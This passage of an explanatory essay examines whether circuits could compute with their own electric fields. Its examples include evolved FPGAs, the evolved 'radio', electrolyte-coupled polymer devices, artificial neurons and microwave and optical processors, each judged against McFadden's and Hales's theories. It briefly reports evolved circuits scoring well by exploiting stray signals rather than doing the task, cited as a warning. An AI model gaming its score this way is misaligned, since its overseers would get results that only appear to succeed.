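C₀ is the wire's capacitance to its general surroundings and C₁ is its capacitance to the neighbouring wire. The factor m is 0 if the neighbour switches in the same direction at the same moment, 1 if it stays still and 2 if it switches the opposite way. If C₀ is 20 femtofarads and C₁ is 1 femtofarad, the total capacitance, C₀ + mC₁, ranges from 20 to 22 femtofarads, so the neighbour can change a 5-nanosecond delay by about half a nanosecond.

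Other mechanisms could produce a similar delay. A switching cell draws current through supply wires shared with its neighbours, which lowers their voltage and slows them down. It also warms the silicon, which changes the speed of nearby transistors. Even an unused input can add capacitance to the wire it is attached to, which would be an ordinary effect of the wiring. The mutations that first made the circuit respond differently to different frequencies involved such inputs.

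Thompson's test could not distinguish these mechanisms. Fixing a cell at a constant value stops it switching, which removes its changing field, supply current and heat together. A more informative test would keep the cell switching but reverse the direction of each switch. Field coupling would then speed up a signal it had previously slowed, while heat and the drain on the power supply would stay much the same.

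If stray capacitance did provide the timing, McFadden could argue that a field was involved after all, because a capacitor stores energy in an electric field. But this is also true of ordinary computer memory, which holds each bit as charge on a capacitor. According to McFadden's theory, conventional computers are not conscious, so he needs a stricter definition of computing with fields.

### The evolved radio

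Layzell also worked on circuits that used fields more obviously. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) describe trying to evolve a 25 kilohertz oscillator from ten transistors, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Ten of the 20 runs came within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate steadily. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. To get the process started, Layzell had rewarded any output, even noise, and the test sampled each circuit for only 2 milliseconds. These circuits scored well by amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The circuit board's copper tracks served as an aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a tiny charge produced a voltage. Many of the circuits that failed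 to oscillate also responded when someone held a hand nearby.

The evidence that a field was involved is much stronger for the evolved radio than for Thompson's circuit, because the radio picked up a signal through the air. However, the radio only received signals from other machines, and McFadden and Hales both need a device that responds to its own field.

Bird and Layzell compare their radio to a device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a solution of ferrous sulphate, where iron threads grew along the paths that carried the most current and dissolved when the current stopped. He trained the device in about half a day to tell a 50 hertz tone from a 100 hertz one, by increasing the current whenever it behaved as he wanted. He also grew a version that detected magnetism.

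### The cost of using side effects

Circuits that depend on such details tend to be fragile. Thompson's discriminator worked across the 10 °C range it had experienced during evolution, centred on about 31 °C. When he warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. When he moved the final population to another corner of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit in the population was within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

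The oscillators were even more sensitive. One stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only with the oscilloscope attached, because they used it as a path to ground. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the story of the radio as a warning that a search process may use anything in its surroundings that affects its score.

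Research on evolving FPGAs in this way nearly stopped around 2000. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, blame the manufacturer's decision to discontinue the type of chip Thompson used. Later chips had secret configuration formats, so researchers no longer knew what each bit did. Whitley and colleagues used a newer chip whose format other engineers had worked out.

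Researchers at Sussex evolved an oscillator on one chip and loaded the same configuration onto three others of the same model. It gave no output on two of them and a completely different signal on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. The output recovered when the chip cooled.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a new version of Thompson's tone discriminator on the same family of chips, with over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier approaches. Faster reconfiguration helps most with tasks that need only a short test. In Thompson's run, loading each circuit took almost no time compared with the five seconds spent playing tones to it.

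Other researchers have applied the method to materials instead of logic gates. *Evolution in Materio* describes a tone discriminator, evolved in a liquid-crystal display, that separated 100 hertz from 5 kilohertz. Some attempts failed, and the researchers again assumed that capacitance was responsible. New Electronics' *Programmable matter could make evolutionary hardware a reality* describes a mixture containing carbon nanotubes. This mixture comes closer to what McFadden wants, because its conductivity seems to depend on the strength of the applied electric field.

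### Evolving circuits that use their own fields

According to McFadden, the Sussex team concluded that evolution had "likely harnessed EMF coupling" between the chip's components. This overstates Thompson's conclusion, since he suggested electromagnetic coupling as one of two possibilities. McFadden cites Thompson's first paper and a 1997 magazine article, both older than the analysis with Layzell. Even if the coupling was electromagnetic, it acted only between neighbouring parts of a chip and adjusted a few delays. In the CEMI theory, by contrast, a single field combines information from neurons across the brain.

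The Sussex experiments do support his more modest claim that selection can exploit physical effects that a designer would ignore. They also suggest how to make selection favour the right effect. Someone evolving a field-sensitive chip would need to shield it from outside signals, or it might evolve into another radio. The score would also have to depend on the field, so each circuit could run twice, once normally and once with its field cancelled, and score points only for what it did better with the field. Without this control, evolution could use the power supply, stray capacitance or anything else that was easier.

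Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, which would make the results more reliable. Selection would then tend to discard circuits that depend on flaws in a single chip. Circuits that use coupling between neighbouring wires could survive, because that coupling depends mainly on the layout the chips share.

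Evolving circuits in simulation would avoid differences between chips. *ECLIPSE* (2026), for example, describes software that evolves antennas in physics simulators. Bird and Layzell object that evolution in simulation cannot produce a new kind of sensor, because the programmer decides in advance which physical influences to include. This matters less for McFadden, who already knows which influence he wants, but calculating the field for every candidate circuit would take a lot of computation.

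Neither method would select for consciousness, because the score measures only behaviour. According to Discover magazine, Thompson's colleague Inman Harvey argued that people will be inclined to see evolved robots as conscious because they cannot analyse how the robots work. Thompson disagreed and did not want to discuss it. Thompson's circuit is a poor example of Harvey's point, since he and Layzell eventually explained most of how it worked.

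## Artificial neurons coupled through a shared electrolyte

Nobody planned the coupling in Thompson's circuit, and he could not prove what carried it. A group at the École des Mines in Gardanne, France, later deliberately coupled an array of devices by putting them in salt water. Their paper, *Neuromorphic device architectures with global connectivity through electrolyte gating* (Gkoupidenis, Koutsouras and Malliaras, 2017), describes 16 small patches of conducting plastic that influenced one another through the liquid, with no wires between them. Neither this group nor the makers of the other devices in this section were trying to build a conscious machine. But brain tissue is also a salty conductor, so the array comes closer to the brain's electrical surroundings than silicon does.

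### How a polymer patch responds to ions

Each patch was 50 micrometres square and half a micrometre thick, and it bridged two gold wires on a glass slide. It was made of PEDOT:PSS, a mixture of two polymers. One carries mobile positive charges along its chains, and the other holds fixed negative charges that balance them. When the liquid is at a higher voltage than the patch, sodium ions move into the patch and balance some of the fixed charges. This reduces the number of mobile charges, so the patch conducts less well. When the voltage is removed, the ions drift out again.

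In an ordinary transistor, the controlling voltage affects only a thin layer at the surface. In an organic electrochemical transistor, ions enter the whole volume of the polymer, so a few tenths of a volt can greatly change its conductivity, according to the review *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic Bioelectronics* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026).

This makes the devices slow. Engineers model the liquid as a resistor R and the polymer as a capacitor C, which takes a time of about

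τ = RC

to charge. With a typical capacitance for this polymer of 40 farads per cubic centimetre, one patch stores charge like a 50-nanofarad capacitor. The resistance of the liquid around it is about 8,000 ohms with 100 millimoles of sodium chloride per litre, 700,000 ohms with 1 millimole, and tens of millions of ohms in purified water. Charging therefore takes about 0.4 milliseconds, 35 milliseconds and several seconds respectively. The main test pulses lasted 50 milliseconds, long enough for the patches to respond fully in the saltiest solution but far too short in purified water.

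### One voltage for sixteen devices

Gkoupidenis and colleagues sent 100-millivolt pulses through each patch while a silver electrode held the liquid at a steady voltage. They defined a patch's connection weight as its output current divided by its output current when the liquid was at zero volts. As they raised the liquid to 700 millivolts, the weights of all 16 patches fell together, almost to zero in the saltiest solution. In purified water, the weights fell only partway. Moving the electrode made practically no difference.

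The liquid's voltage could also control when signals got through. A brief 600-millivolt pulse on the liquid blocked transmission, and an inverted pulse briefly allowed it. A slow oscillation in that voltage opened and closed all the patches together. In one test, a patch received ten pulses a second while the liquid's voltage followed a rhythm based on one cycle a second, and the output mostly followed the slower rhythm. The researchers compared this to how brain rhythms give neurons short windows in which to respond.

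In a follow-up experiment, Koutsouras, Prodromakis and colleagues gave the devices independent random inputs (*Functional Connectivity of Organic Neuromorphic Devices by Global Voltage Oscillations*, 2019). A shared oscillation still synchronised the devices' outputs at a particular point in its cycle. The researchers likened this to the binding of activity in different brain regions.

In both experiments, a laboratory instrument supplied the rhythm that the devices followed, whereas in the CEMI theory neurons generate the field that then acts on them.

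### Signals that cross the liquid

The patches could also affect one another directly. Gkoupidenis and colleagues disconnected the silver electrode, sent a pulse into one patch and measured the current through another. The second patch responded about 5% as strongly as it did to a pulse on its own input. This figure fell to about 2% in the dilute solution and to zero in purified water.

The patches are coupled electrically. The pulse changes the voltage of the liquid almost at once, which pushes ions into or out of the other patches from the liquid beside them. The ions do not travel from one patch to the next, because neighbouring patches were 5 millimetres apart and salt takes more than two hours to diffuse that far.

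To test whether a patch could detect coincident inputs, the team sent 10-millisecond pulses into three other patches and varied the time between the pulses. The output was largest when all three pulses arrived together, with smaller peaks when only two did. The pulses' combined effect was slightly larger than the sum of their separate effects.

This is mostly addition, as superposition predicts. One pulse about three times as strong might produce a similar output, so a device would also need a threshold to detect coincidences reliably, like the transistor in the red-ball example.

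The liquid saves a lot of wiring by connecting all 120 pairs of the 16 patches, but it gives an engineer little control over any one pair. Artificial neural networks learn by adjusting connections individually, while here the geometry and the amount of salt set all the connection strengths together. Gkoupidenis and colleagues suggest replacing the solution with a material that conducts ions better in some directions than in others, so that connection strength would depend on position.

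### How closely the liquid resembles brain tissue

Salt water has an advantage over silicon and air for copying the brain's field. Air contains almost no mobile charge, so a charged object's field spreads through it freely. In the glass of a chip, stray trapped electrons can swamp the weak fields that Hales wants to copy. In a solution with 100 millimoles of salt per litre, mobile ions gather around any fixed charge and screen its field within about a nanometre, so a lasting field in the body of the liquid needs a current to maintain it, as it does in the brain. The formula φ = I / (4πσr) applies to both, so a designer could copy a neuron's sources with real currents.

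This solution conducts nearly four times as well as brain tissue, where cells take up most of the space. A designer could compensate for the difference with stronger currents or less salt. A plain solution also conducts evenly, unlike tissue.

However, the array uses its liquid differently than the brain does. When the silver electrode holds the solution at a steady voltage, ions flow only until the patches have charged. The whole liquid is then at nearly the same voltage and contains almost no field, which is why the electrode's position didn't matter.

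In ephaptic coupling, a neuron responds to the difference in voltage between its two ends, so it would not respond to such a uniform voltage. If an experimenter raised all the fluid around a cell by 100 millivolts, the inside would rise by the same amount and the voltage across the membrane would stay the same. A patch responds because a gold wire connects it to the laboratory's electrical ground, which does not rise with the liquid.

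The wires at each device also explain why the signals reach so far. A neuron's current source and sink lie close together, so their effects nearly cancel at a distance. The array has no wires between its devices, but current that enters the liquid at one patch can leave through another and complete the circuit through the wires at each device and the laboratory's instruments. Almost all the resistance is in the liquid right beside the two patches, so tripling the distance between them from 5 to 15 millimetres would change the total resistance by less than 1%.

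### Later arrays, and efforts to stop the coupling

*Multifunctional Organic Materials, Devices, and Mechanisms for Neuroscience, Neuromorphic Computing, and Bioelectronics* describes a device in which other researchers later used a shared electrolyte as a communication channel. The device can distinguish events that occur at random at different inputs.

Lee and colleagues describe a 2021 network of branching polymer fibres that sorted recordings of heartbeats into normal and abnormal. The fibres sit in a salt solution similar to body fluid, and they respond in complicated ways that depend on recent inputs, because ions take time to move in and out of them. The researchers trained only a simple final stage that read the network's outputs, an approach known as reservoir computing.

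A 2025 device joined three fibres in a Y shape. How ions moved between the branches depended on which branch received a voltage, so current flowed more easily in one direction than the other. The shape of the fibres therefore affected what the device computed, making it more like a brain than a device with 16 identical squares.

But engineers who want dense arrays now mostly see coupling through the liquid as a fault. Lee and colleagues warn that when devices are close together, stray ions can disturb the values stored in neighbouring ones. Diffusion matters much more at that scale, since salt crosses 25 micrometres in about a fifth of a second. Remedies include giving each device its own patch of electrolyte, cutting trenches between devices, and using gels in which ions move slowly.

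These remedies could also help test field coupling. An engineer could build the same circuit twice, once with a shared electrolyte and once with a separate pool for each device, so any difference in behaviour would come from the shared liquid. Separate pools would be a better field-off control than purified water, which also changes how each patch responds to its own inputs.

### Devices that match voltages or spikes

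Most artificial neurons copy the electrical output of a single cell but not the medium between cells. Engineers have built them from silicon, plastic, metal oxides and printed flakes.

The silicon version came from the University of Bath, where Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues built circuits that imitate the main types of ion channel (*Optimal solid state neurons*, 2019). They recorded the voltage of rat neurons while injecting a varying current, and a computer adjusted the circuit model until it reproduced the recording. The model then predicted the neurons' responses to 60 other current patterns with 94% to 97% agreement.

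That score is a weak test of spike prediction because it compares the whole voltage trace, and spikes take up little of it. If a cell fires ten times a second and each spike lasts a millisecond, a flat line at the resting voltage would score about 90%. Abu-Hassan and colleagues also measured how often predicted and real spikes coincided, on a scale where zero is chance and 100% is perfect. Their four examples scored 29% and 43% for a neuron from the hippocampus, and 56% and 71% for one that helps control breathing. Some of the shortfall may arise because living cells do not repeat their spike times exactly.

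Plastic neurons work more slowly but respond to chemistry as well as current. In *Organic electrochemical neurons and synapses with ion mediated spiking* (2022), Harikesh, Yang and colleagues printed a circuit in which charge builds up on a capacitor until an amplifier switches on and produces a spike. A transistor then drains the charge, and the cycle repeats. The circuit fired at most about once every four seconds, and adding salt raised its rate by up to 25%. When the researchers connected it to a Venus flytrap, a strong input made the circuit fire often enough to close the trap, but a weak one did not.

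Ji, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Single-transistor organic electrochemical neurons*, replaced that circuit with a single transistor. Its polymer conducts well when it contains a moderate number of ions and poorly when it contains many. Incoming current charges the device while the polymer holds many ions. Once the voltage passes about 0.45 volts, the polymer starts to conduct well after a short delay, and the charge leaks away. The voltage drops below its starting level, the polymer slowly goes back to conducting poorly, and charging begins again. By changing the input current and the control voltage, the team reproduced 17 kinds of neuronal behaviour, including bursts of spikes and firing that slows under a constant input.

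The transistor spiked in solutions of ammonium bromide and ammonium chloride. Its spiking depends on hysteresis. In sodium chloride solution, the closest of the three to body fluid, the hysteresis was absent at the same control voltage and only slight at higher ones. A device that uses ions to imitate a neuron can therefore work best in a liquid quite unlike brain fluid.

The University of Southern California's artificial neuron uses a solid oxide instead of a liquid. USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* (2025) describes silver ions moving through the oxide. *Ion-Based Memristive Devices Unlock Compact and Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, an account by the research group, explains that a voltage makes the silver form a conducting thread, which dissolves when the voltage stops. The thread's growth and decay imitate how a neuron gradually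 adds up its inputs and forgets them. With one transistor and one resistor, the device reproduces six functions, including a threshold for firing and a recovery period after each spike. Joshua Yang, who led the work, says the physics of the moving ions is very similar to that in neurons, but that silver is difficult to use in ordinary chip factories.

Northwestern University's neurons, announced in 2026, provide the most direct evidence that living cells respond to signals from artificial ones. The university's *Printed Neurons Communicate With Living Brain Cells* describes a device printed from flakes of molybdenum disulphide and graphene. Current breaks down leftover polymer in the ink unevenly, forming a narrow conducting path that produces sudden spikes. When researchers applied the device's signals to slices of mouse cerebellum, the neurons there responded. Mark Hersam, who led the study,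 says earlier organic neurons spiked too slowly and metal-oxide ones too fast. Organic devices are getting faster, and Lee and colleagues describe one from 2025 that can fire more than 140 times a second. Hersam also told Live Science, in *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells*, that the main remaining problem is combining such devices into complete circuits.

The table gives size and energy use where the teams reported them.

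| Artificial neuron | What it matched | Size | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon (Abu-Hassan and colleagues) | Voltage of two types of rat neuron | – | 0.58 nanojoules per spike |
| Printed plastic (Harikesh and colleagues) | Spiking that depends on current and salt | Transistor channels 2,000 by 200 micrometres | At most 15 microwatts |
| Single transistor (Ji and colleagues) | 17 firing behaviours | 177 square micrometres | As little as 4.7 nanojoules per spike |
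| Silver ions (USC Viterbi) | Six neuronal functions | Footprint of one transistor | – |
| Printed flakes (Northwestern University) | Timing, duration and shape of spikes | – | – |

The teams tested these devices by recording voltages and currents at their terminals, and the Northwestern team also observed how living cells responded. They do not report mapping the field around any of the devices.

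### The same voltage with a different field

Hales's point that a device can match a voltage without matching the field applies to all these devices, because the field depends on where the current enters and leaves the cell. In the earlier example, a source and sink 100 micrometres apart gave a potential of about 0.024 microvolts at 1 millimetre. That current could enter at the cell body and leave through a dendrite behind it.

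If two thinner dendrites pointing in opposite directions replace the single one and together draw the same current, half the current leaves 100 micrometres behind the cell body and half leaves 100 micrometres in front. An electrode inside the cell body can record exactly the same voltage over time as before, but one at the same point outside now records about −0.003 microvolts, which is roughly a ninth as large as the earlier potential and opposite in sign.

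The Bath circuit copies a neuron's voltage without its field because its model contains no distances. The model treats the cell body as a single compartment, so every current crosses the membrane at the same place. Once the experimenter stops injecting current, the inward and outward currents are equal at every moment, and the formula for the outside potential gives zero. Abu-Hassan and colleagues note that representing active dendrites would require a second compartment. This would separate a source from a sink in the model, but an engineer could still put the two circuits anywhere on the chip.

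The chip produces a field, but the field's shape depends on the layout of the metal wires that carry current from the power supply to ground. Two layouts of the same circuit could produce the same voltage trace but different fields. The circuit's voltages range from 0 to 1.8 volts, about 12 times the neuron's range, so the field's strength would also need adjusting. In the silver-ion neuron, current flows through a tiny thread between two electrodes, a path very different from the loop of current along a dendrite.

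The Northwestern experiment has the same problem. The mouse neurons responded to a signal of the right shape and duration, and an ordinary laboratory stimulator that produced the same signal should have the same effect. The experiment shows that the timing of the printed neuron's output suits living cells, but not that the spatial pattern of the field around the device resembles that of a neuron's field.

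None of this is a defect for most purposes. An implant that controls breathing needs to send the right signal through its electrodes, and the shape of the field elsewhere matters little. The shape does matter for Hales's neuromimetic chip, which is supposed to copy the field itself, and for McFadden's theory, in which the field's pattern carries the content of thought.

Organic neurons would be the easiest to bring closer to that goal because they already work in a conducting liquid. A designer could shape one like a pyramidal cell, with current entering the liquid at one end and leaving it at the other, and disconnect the liquid from any outside voltage. Moving a fine electrode around the device as it spiked would show whether its field matched that of a real cell. Putting several in one pool would then show whether their spikes could affect the timing of their neighbours' spikes without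 an outside clock.

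## Processors that compute with microwaves and light

An electrolyte carries slowly changing voltages between devices, whereas the parts McFadden lists for his field layer, such as antennas, resonators, waveguides and metamaterials, handle microwaves or light. Engineers already compute with these parts, mainly to process fast signals with little power. Their devices show what kind of field HyDEMF would contain and how far that field could change the circuits that produce it.

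### A microwave circuit on a chip

Data arriving at 10 billion bits a second contain frequencies of tens of gigahertz, and conventional receivers need fast circuits that use a lot of power to sample them. *An integrated microwave neural network for broadband computation and communication* (Govind, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip built at Cornell University that instead lets the data disturb a set of microwave oscillators.

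The central part is a waveguide made from a folded metal track. Diodes along it act as capacitors whose capacitance depends on voltage, so a strong signal changes the frequencies at which the waveguide resonates. Transistors replace the energy the waves lose and keep the circuit oscillating at a comb of neighbouring frequencies around 12 gigahertz, which incoming data distort.

The team programs the chip by opening and closing switches between this waveguide and a plainer one, in a pattern of 150 million bits a second. A spectrum analyser outside the chip measures the output, and a computer combines 625 of its readings in a weighted sum. Govind and colleagues kept this last step linear so that the chip would have to do the nonlinear processing. The analyser also adds some nonlinearity, because it measures the signal's power rather than its field.

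When the chip counted the 1s in random 32-bit sequences, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 14% for always guessing 16. It identified which of 11 encoding schemes a radio signal used about 88% of the time. It also imitated a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, with an accuracy of 81% to 85%, though always answering 1 would be right 75% of the time if the score counts each output bit separately.

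The oscillators occupy 0.088 square millimetres and use about 160 milliwatts, not counting the laboratory instruments and the computer. The team repeated each sequence while the analyser averaged its readings, so the system as tested was slower than the data rate suggests.

The circuit is too small to hold a wave pattern. The wavelength inside a material is

λ = c / (f√εᵣ)

Here c is the speed of light, f is the frequency and εᵣ is the material's relative permittivity, about 11.9 for silicon. At 12 gigahertz the wavelength is 25 millimetres in air and about 7 millimetres in silicon, but the circuit's longer side is only 0.34 millimetres. The circuit computes with oscillating voltages and currents in compact resonators, and it is too small for a pattern of crests and troughs to spread across it.

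### How a metasurface adds up waves

A metasurface is a thin sheet of small tiles that each change a passing wave. In *Multifunctional movable-type coding metasurface enabling reconfigurable diffractive neural networks* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the tiles come in eight kinds, which delay a 14 gigahertz wave by different fractions of a cycle. To recognise handwritten digits from 1 to 4, the team fitted 400 tiles by hand into each of three layers spaced 12 centimetres apart.

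A horn antenna sends a wave towards a metal plate with holes in the shape of a digit. Each input is 1 where a hole lets the wave through and 0 where the metal blocks it. The wave from each hole spreads out over the first layer, where every tile delays the part that reaches it. The delayed waves then spread to the second layer and on to the third, which delay them again in the same way. After the third layer, the waves overlap on an output plane, where a probe measures the field in four regions, one for each digit. The region with the most energy indicates the digit.

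The tiles set the weights of the sum because the wave from each hole reaches a detector by many routes. If route 1 delivers a wave of strength a₁ with a delay of θ₁, and so on, the weight for that hole is

w = a₁e^(iθ₁) + a₂e^(iθ₂) + …

Each term can be drawn as an arrow whose length is the wave's strength and whose direction shows its delay, with one full turn per cycle. Two routes of strength 1 give a weight of 2 if their delays match, about 1.4 if they differ by a quarter of a cycle, and 0 if they differ by half a cycle. The routes from another hole have different lengths, so the same tiles give that hole a different weight. The field at the detector is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight.

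A computer had chosen the delays by simulating the device, and the simulated device reached an accuracy of 96.6%. The real device classified 37 of 40 samples correctly, or 92.5%. With so few samples, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 97%. After the team spent 20 minutes replacing about 300 tiles in the last layer, the device distinguished four letters with the same measured accuracy. It is about 28 centimetres wide and 48 centimetres long. The tiles need no power, but the antenna and the probe do, and Yu and colleagues don't report how much in their main text.

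### Where the nonlinearity comes from

Adding layers to this device gives a designer more weights to adjust, but the layers are linear, so together they still compute only a weighted sum. The only nonlinear step comes at the end, when the probe's readings are converted to energies.

The Cornell chip gets its nonlinearity from diodes and transistors in the path of the signal. A designer can also get it from a structure that handles waves linearly, by putting the data into the structure instead of the wave. Suppose a wave bounces off an adjustable reflector of strength r, and a fraction s of the reflected wave returns to bounce again. The total reflected wave is

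r + sr² + s²r³ + … = r / (1 − sr)

If s is 0.5, doubling the data value r from 0.5 to 1 triples the output, from about 0.67 to 2. Superposition still holds, since doubling the incoming wave at a fixed setting exactly doubles the output.

Hammami, Le Magoarou and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity of Programmable-Metasurface-Based Physical Neural Networks*, simulated a small cavity with 100 adjustable elements that affect one another. When the elements interacted strongly and the data controlled the phases of their reflections, a single layer could closely reproduce a complicated curve. Extra layers partly made up for weak interaction.

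At Zhejiang University, You, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel nonlinear neuromorphic computing with temporal encoding*, tested a related idea at about 4.1 gigahertz. They used three panels, each 23 centimetres square with 144 cells that a diode could switch between two states. Each panel alternated between a pattern that represented the data and patterns of trained weights, in a cycle of eight steps lasting 8 microseconds. Because a wave reflects off one panel after another, their effects multiply. In simplified form, two panels that combine the data d with weights w₁ and w₂ give

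(w₁ + d)(w₂ + d) = w₁w₂ + (w₁ + w₂)d + d²

The last term is nonlinear in the data, and a third panel adds a term in d³. The team used the panels to classify faces by gender and expression and to steer a vehicle through a maze. They show the face results in charts and, like Yu and colleagues, give no power figure in the main text.

### Processors that use light

Many optical chips compute weighted sums with interferometers, which split light between two paths, delay one and recombine them. With no delay, all the light leaves by one output. A delay of half a cycle sends it all to the other, and delays in between split it between the two. *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026) describes an early chip that used 56 interferometers to recognise vowels.

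A much larger optical processor, called PACE, has more than 16,000 components on one chip. It performs 8.19 trillion operations a second, or 2.38 trillion a second per watt including its lasers, which implies a power of about 3.4 watts. Nvidia's H100 graphics processor peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second and 1.41 trillion a second per watt. Hadia and colleagues caution against calculating an advantage from such figures, because the two kinds of chip count operations differently and calculate with different precision. The figures are therefore weak evidence for McFadden's hope that computing with fields would save energy.

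Optical processors often use electronics for nonlinear operations. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) describes an Analog Optical Computer at Microsoft Research that uses light for linear operations and analogue electronics for nonlinear ones.

Waveguides also resemble wires in that they keep the light in an optical chip on separate paths until the designer wants it to combine, and engineers treat leakage between them as a fault. McFadden's field layer is supposed to be a workspace that all the components share, so an open space between metasurfaces, or a cavity full of reflections, is a better model for it.

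### Wave patterns and the brain's slow field

The table shows how many wavelengths fit across the microwave devices, a hypothetical 2-centimetre silicon chip and a human head. The wavelengths are those in silicon for the two chips, in air for the metasurface devices and in brain tissue for the head.

| System | Frequency | Width | Wavelength | Wavelengths across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell circuit (Govind and colleagues) | 12 GHz | 0.34 mm | 7 mm | 0.05 |
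| Three reflecting panels (You and colleagues) | 4.1 GHz | 230 mm | 73 mm | 3 |
| Three layers of tiles (Yu and colleagues) | 14 GHz | 280 mm | 21 mm | 13 |
| Hypothetical silicon chip | 30 GHz | 20 mm | 2.9 mm | 7 |
| Human head, gamma rhythm | 40 Hz | 200 mm | 900 m | 0.0002 |

The brain's quasi-static field can still have fine detail, because its sources are small and close together, but the detail does not travel. If a flat sheet of sources makes a pattern that repeats every distance Λ, the field of that pattern at a height z above the sheet is proportional to

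e^(−2πz/Λ)

In a quasi-static field, a pattern that repeats every millimetre is more than 500 times weaker 1 millimetre away. Waves do not fade this way when the pattern is coarser than the wavelength. In the tile device, a pattern that repeats every 3 centimetres can cross the 12-centimetre gap between layers without fading, whereas in a quasi-static field it would shrink to about a hundred-billionth of its strength. This is why a wave device can combine detailed information from distant inputs in one place, while neurons mostly respond to the fields of their near neighbours.

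A wave also continues after its source has changed. The signal takes about 1.6 nanoseconds to travel the length of the tile device, so for that long the field can contain information that its source has lost. The brain's quasi-static field cannot do this, so a wave processor would fit McFadden's idea that the field holds information distinct from the information in matter better than the brain does.

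McFadden's theory specifies no frequency, so a wave processor could be a candidate for consciousness, although his evidence comes from slow fields. If he decides that consciousness requires a slow field like the brain's, most of the parts on his list are unsuitable, and an array of devices in an electrolyte would be a better starting point. For Hales, a wave processor's frequency is irrelevant, because the processor does not reproduce the field of a neuron's membrane.

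### Signals that go one way and signals that return

McFadden also requires the field to change the logic that generates it. The tile device does not meet this requirement, because its wave travels from the antenna to the probe without changing the tiles.

The Cornell chip contains a feedback loop in which the microwave voltage changes the diodes' capacitance, which changes the oscillation, much as a neuron's voltage changes the channels that produce it. But the waves don't affect the pattern of bits that programs the chip, which comes from an outside generator. Many ordinary electronic oscillators also feed their output back to the transistors that sustain it, so this kind of loop cannot by itself distinguish a conscious machine from a radio.

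Hadia and colleagues describe a radio-frequency machine that computes by feeding its output back to its input. For example, if each pass halves the signal and adds an input of 1, a signal that starts at 0 becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and settles at 2, the solution of x = 0.5x + 1. The machine works at 45 megahertz and uses 25 adjustable channels to solve five such equations at once. The signal does not change the channels' settings while the machine solves these equations. In another mode, the settings change from one step to the next, which allows the machine to solve nonlinear problems.

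In the maze experiment by You and colleagues, the panels represent the maze and the vehicle's position, and the strongest signal among four receivers gives the next move. A computer reads the receivers and a reconfigurable chip updates the panels, which changes the next field. The field therefore influences the digital logic that shapes it, but only through a measuring instrument, a network cable and a computer.

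That route seems too indirect for HyDEMF, in which the field is supposed to act on the logic gates themselves. But McFadden counts EEG-controlled prostheses as an example of his theory's loop, and they also depend on an instrument and a computer, so he has no obvious reason to reject the maze machine. A computer that calculated the receivers' readings accurately enough could steer the machine's vehicle along the same path with the microwaves switched off.

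## What a field-generating machine would need and whether it can be built

The maze machine that You and colleagues built needed a computer to close its feedback loop. Neurons do not need one, because the membranes that produce the field also respond to it. The table compares the living, engineered and proposed systems on this and other points.

| System | What makes the field | Medium | Frequency | What responds to the field | Does the loop close? | What experiments have shown |
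|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slices of brain tissue | Currents through neurons' membranes | Salty tissue | Mostly below 100 Hz | Voltage-sensitive channels | Yes | Slow waves cross a cut of up to 400 µm |
| Printed neurons of Striebel and colleagues | Spikes in up to four axons | Culture fluid | About 1 kHz | Channels in neighbouring axons | Probably | Slower, more synchronous spikes with synapses blocked |
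| Thompson's evolved circuit | Switching logic cells | Silicon and glass | Inputs of 1 and 10 kHz | Possibly signals on nearby wires | Unclear | Some unconnected cells affected the output |
| Electrolyte array of Gkoupidenis and colleagues | Voltage pulses on polymer patches | Salt water | Pulses of 10–50 ms | Other patches | No | About 5% coupling without wires |
| Cornell microwave chip | Transistors and diodes | Resonators on silicon | About 12 GHz | The same diodes | Only within the oscillator | Identified types of radio signal |
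| Reflecting panels of You and colleagues | An antenna | Air | 4.1 GHz | Four receivers | Only through a computer | Steered a vehicle through a maze |
| HyDEMF, proposed by McFadden | Antennas in logic circuits | Resonators, waveguides and metamaterials | Unspecified | Field-sensitive gates | In the design | No machine exists |
| Neuromimetic chip, proposed by Hales | Currents across artificial membrane | Chip materials | Same as neurons | Artificial ion channels | In the design | Passive test piece, no published measurements |

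Living neurons are the only separate units in the table that clearly influence one another through a field they jointly produce, with no instrument in between. To do the same with manufactured parts, a machine would need sources arranged so that the field carries information, receivers sensitive enough to respond to it, feedback from the receivers to the sources, a signal that exceeds the noise by some margin, and a way to learn.

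### Arranging the sources

Because the electric field is the slope of the potential, as *Computational Modeling of Single Neuron Extracellular Electric Potentials* explains, the field of a point source in tissue has the strength

E = I / (4πσr²)

A current of 1 nanoampere in a medium with a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre produces a field of about 0.1 millivolts per millimetre at a distance of 50 micrometres. About 20 such sources would produce 2 millivolts per millimetre, the lower end of the range McFadden relies on, if they were all synchronised, 50 micrometres from the receiver and on the same side of it.

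The sources' positions matter as much as their timing because a field has a direction. If the 20 sources surrounded the receiver evenly, their fields would cancel however well synchronised they were. In random positions, they would typically produce about 0.5 millivolts per millimetre. The ideal arrangement would be hard to find in brain tissue, because at the density Hales gives for the cortex, only about 26 cells lie within 50 micrometres of any point.

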